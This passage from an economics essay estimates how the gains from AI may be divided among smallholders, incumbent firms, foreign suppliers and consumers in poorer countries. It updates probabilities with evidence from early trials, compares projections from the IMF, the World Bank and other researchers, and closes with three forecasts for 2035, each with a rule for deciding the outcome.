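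| Chance that the group gains | Equal weights | Ownership weights | Complements weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallholders | 43% | 54% | 36% |
| Incumbents | 71% | 75% | 68% |
| Foreign suppliers | 67% | 77% | 50% |
| Consumers | 79% | 71% | 82% |

In the smallholder row, smallholders seem to do better the more AI resembles a technology owned by a foreign firm. This odd result arises because cotton seed was the only one of the five technologies that clearly raised small farmers' earnings, and it did so because it was a farm input, regardless of who owned the patent. Giving a case more weight because it resembles AI in one way also gives more weight to all its other features.

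Choosing the weights separately for each question is better. Ownership directly affects what foreign suppliers earn, so 77% is the better figure for them. Whether smallholders gain depends more on complements and local fit, so 36% is the better figure for them.

Recent data on AI use support giving some weight to complements and local fit. Researchers at Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab compared 147 economies in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025). Countries whose main languages have little digital text had about 20% fewer AI users than their income, electricity, internet access and population age would predict. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of language from the effects of other things those countries share.

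### Adding the early results from AI

The early trials should change these figures only a little. To apply Bayes' rule, we convert the probability to odds and multiply by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Few trials have measured what smallholders earn from AI, and the evidence for a gain is weak. If evidence this weak would turn up 60% of the time when AI was going to raise smallholders' earnings, and 90% of the time when it wasn't, the odds of a gain fall by a third. That lowers the 36% estimate to 27%, and the 54% estimate from the ownership weights to 43%. A forecaster who thinks that trials of older tools reveal nothing about the tools of 2035 would leave both estimates unchanged, which is reasonable given how fast the models have improved.

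Early evidence suggests that incumbents will gain from AI. In Kenya, business owners who were already doing well gained from an AI mentor, while struggling ones lost. The World Bank cites Chinese studies in which AI raised productivity more in large firms and in firms that were already productive. If such results are 1.5 times as likely in a world where incumbents gain as in one where they don't, the probability that incumbents gain rises from 68–75% to 76–82%.

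### Published projections divide the gains between countries

Economists have published several projections of AI's effect on growth. Nearly all of them are about how much richer each country will become, and few cover who within each country will benefit.

In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) used the International Monetary Fund's model of the world economy. They assumed that a region's productivity gain depends on how many of its workers do jobs that AI can affect, and on an index of preparedness that covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The index is 0.77 for the United States and 0.35 for low-income countries. The difference in preparedness alone therefore cuts low-income countries' productivity gain to 45% of the American gain.

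In Cerutti and colleagues' optimistic scenario, AI raises output after ten years by 5.4% in the United States, 4.4% in the European Union and Switzerland, and 2.7% in low-income countries. The United States therefore gains exactly twice as much as low-income countries, and Europe 1.6 times as much. The cautious scenario gives gains of 1.8%, 1.5% and 0.9%. Cerutti and colleagues say rich economies could gain more than twice as much as low-income ones, but the ratio exceeds two only in comparison with a leftover group of mostly low-income countries, which gains 2.2% in the optimistic scenario. If export controls or other barriers halved poorer countries' productivity gains, the American gain would be more than three times that of low-income countries.

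The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) assumes the opposite, that productivity rises equally everywhere. Until 2039, AI adds 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth in one scenario, 1 point in another, and enough to match the strongest decade on record in the third, which would lift global productivity growth from about 0.8% to 2.7% a year. By comparison, the World Bank estimates that electricity added about 0.9 points a year in Europe, but only after factories had spent decades adapting. It calls its scenarios upper bounds and describes equal gains as especially optimistic for developing countries.

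The World Bank's World Development Report adjusts the projected gains from AI for each group of countries. Potential growth, the fastest pace an economy can sustain without pushing up inflation, rises from 1.2% a year to between 1.3% and 3.6% in advanced economies, and from 4.1% to at most 4.9% in developing ones. About two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains comes from lower adoption in developing economies, and a third from their having fewer jobs that AI can affect.

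These figures hold adoption at its current level. But in the same report, the Bank projects that the share of people using AI in low- and middle-income countries will rise more than tenfold by 2035, so the growth figures may be too low for those countries. It also projects that the gap in use with rich countries will widen from 24 to 46 percentage points over the same period. That widening depends on the adoption curves the Bank chose, in which 95% of people in rich countries use AI by 2055 but only 75% do elsewhere.

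AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries even if it were free. In *Heterogeneous Bribery, Technology Choice, and Capital Accumulation*, Olimov, Tsai and Yang (2025) modelled firms in 148 countries to study corruption, then used the model to estimate the effect of free access to generative AI. They assumed that AI makes every "modern" firm, meaning one with a lot of capital per worker, 20% more productive. In the model, output rises by 20.8% in low-income countries and 22.7% in high-income ones, because high-income countries have more of these firms.

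The result reverses when the technology makes modern firms cheaper to run. If their fixed operating costs fall by 20%, output rises by 12.1% in low-income countries and 10.7% in high-income ones, because more new firms in poor countries can afford to be modern. Consumption rises by 10.3% in poor countries and 10.4% in rich ones, so the consumption gap would stay about the same, although Olimov and colleagues conclude that it would narrow along with the output gap.

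The 20% is an assumption, and nothing in the model is specific to AI. Unlike the IMF's model, though, it gives results for groups within a country. In the model, free AI raises output in low-income countries by 20.8% but wages by only 14.2%, and modern firms' share of output grows. That favours owners of capital-intensive firms over workers, which fits the early evidence on incumbents.

| Projection | Assumption about poor countries | Extra output or growth, poor versus rich | Divides gains within countries? |
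|---|---|---|---|
| Cerutti and colleagues | Less prepared, fewer exposed jobs | 2.7% versus 5.4% (US) after ten years | No |
| World Bank, June 2026 scenarios | Same productivity gain as rich countries | Equal by assumption | No |
| World Bank, World Development Report | Adoption stays at current levels | Up to 0.8 versus 2.4 points a year | No |
| Olimov and colleagues | Free access, fewer modern firms | 20.8% versus 22.7% in the long run | Partly: wages and modern firms |

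*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, by Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion for the short run using a different method. From data on 56 economies and 16 industries, it finds that generative AI is likely to favour advanced economies, partly because they have more knowledge-intensive industries.

The same projected rise in national income can mean different gains for smallholder families. Suppose they earn a fifth of national income, and AI raises national income by the IMF model's 2.7%. Their income rises by 1.35% if they receive a tenth of the gain, and by about 4% if they receive three-tenths. Cerutti and colleagues say they leave out inequality within countries. Their model also has no foreign ownership, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the gain foreign suppliers keep.

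The exposure figures behind these projections can miss AI's effect on families who depend on money from abroad. Murugan (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, estimated how many jobs AI can affect in 141 countries and found that Europe and Central Asia are 50% more exposed than sub-Saharan Africa. Tajikistan's exposure is below average, but money sent home by workers in Russia equals 37% of its national income. Russian jobs are highly exposed, and once Murugan counts them, Tajikistan moves above the average. A smallholder who lives partly on remittances could likewise suffer from AI without using it.

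### Three forecasts to check in 2035

A forecast is checkable if it names, before anyone knows the outcome, a data source and a rule for deciding the answer. The three forecasts below illustrate the method and are not confident predictions. Three outcomes would be far too few to show whether the method works.

| By the end of 2035 | Probability | Data source |
|---|---|---|
| AI services raise smallholders' consumption per person by at least 3% on average | 35% | Randomised trials in the American Economic Association's public registry |
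| Older firms' share of sales rises more in industries exposed to AI than in others | 57% | World Bank Enterprise Surveys |
| Foreign suppliers keep less than 10% of the surplus from AI / 10–50% / more than half | 45% / 40% / 15% | Studies that pay people to stop using AI, plus records of what they pay |

Will AI services raise smallholders' consumption? The answer is yes if partial pooling of the results from all qualifying trials gives an average gain of at least 3%. A trial qualifies if it tests an AI service in a low- or lower-middle-income country and follows at least 500 smallholder households for a year or more. Researchers must also have registered it before collecting results, so that disappointing trials count too. If fewer than five trials qualify, the question is void.

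The threshold comes from a review that put the effect of digital information on farm incomes at about 6%. For a family that earns half its income from farming, that is 3% of the total. The probability is the midpoint of the 27% and 43% reached above, because two adjustments to it roughly cancel out. Consumption includes gains that the smallholder column leaves out, such as help with finding paid work or claiming a benefit, but a 3% rise is harder to achieve than one that is just large enough to measure. Trials of this kind would not measure any fall in food prices, so smallholders who buy food could gain more than this forecast implies.

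One question to forecast is whether AI will favor older firms' market share over that of newer firms. Enterprise Surveys record firms' sales and the year they started, so they can be used to compare the two groups. The comparison covers every low- or lower-middle-income country with one survey from 2026 or earlier and another published by the end of 2035. Older firms are those that have operated for at least ten years, and industries are split into a half more exposed to AI and a half less exposed. The answer is yes if, in most of these countries, older firms' share of sales rose more, or fell less, in the more exposed half. The question can be settled only if at least ten countries have the required surveys.

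Comparing industries helps separate the effect of AI from other changes over a decade, such as a recession that kills young firms. Incumbents have roughly a 79% chance of gaining, but to raise their share they must gain more than newcomers. The World Bank notes that AI gives small, young firms cheap access to marketing, design and coding, and counts more than 3,600 AI-related start-ups in developing countries. This lowers the chance that incumbents have a real advantage to about two in three. The surveys are also noisy, because a few big firms can dominate a country's total sales. If they show the right direction 70% of the time, the probability of a yes is ⅔ × 70% + ⅓ × 30%, or 57%.

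**Foreign suppliers' share of the surplus.** The rule uses studies in low- and lower-middle-income countries that pay randomly chosen users real money to go without AI for at least a month. The smallest payment a user would accept for this measures what she gains from the service after paying for it. The foreign suppliers' share is what users pay them, divided by the sum of those payments and the users' gains. Like the cotton studies, this calculation counts the whole fee as profit, so it overstates the share. The answer is the median share across studies.

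In the five cotton-growing countries, the gene owners' share was below 10% in one, between 10% and 50% in three, and above 50% in one. Adding one to each count, as Laplace's rule does, gives probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% that AI companies' share will fall in those ranges. The American survey of chatbot users lowers this forecast, because companies would have kept only about 8% of the American surplus even if Americans had paid every dollar that companies earned from consumers worldwide.

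The shift should be modest because the survey covered hypothetical choices in a rich country and left out businesses, which pay more often than individuals do. Suppliers could also raise prices if open models fall behind. The greatest risk to this forecast is that nobody runs the studies. The question would then be void, and foreign suppliers' share of the gain from AI would remain as uncertain as it was for phones and mobile money.
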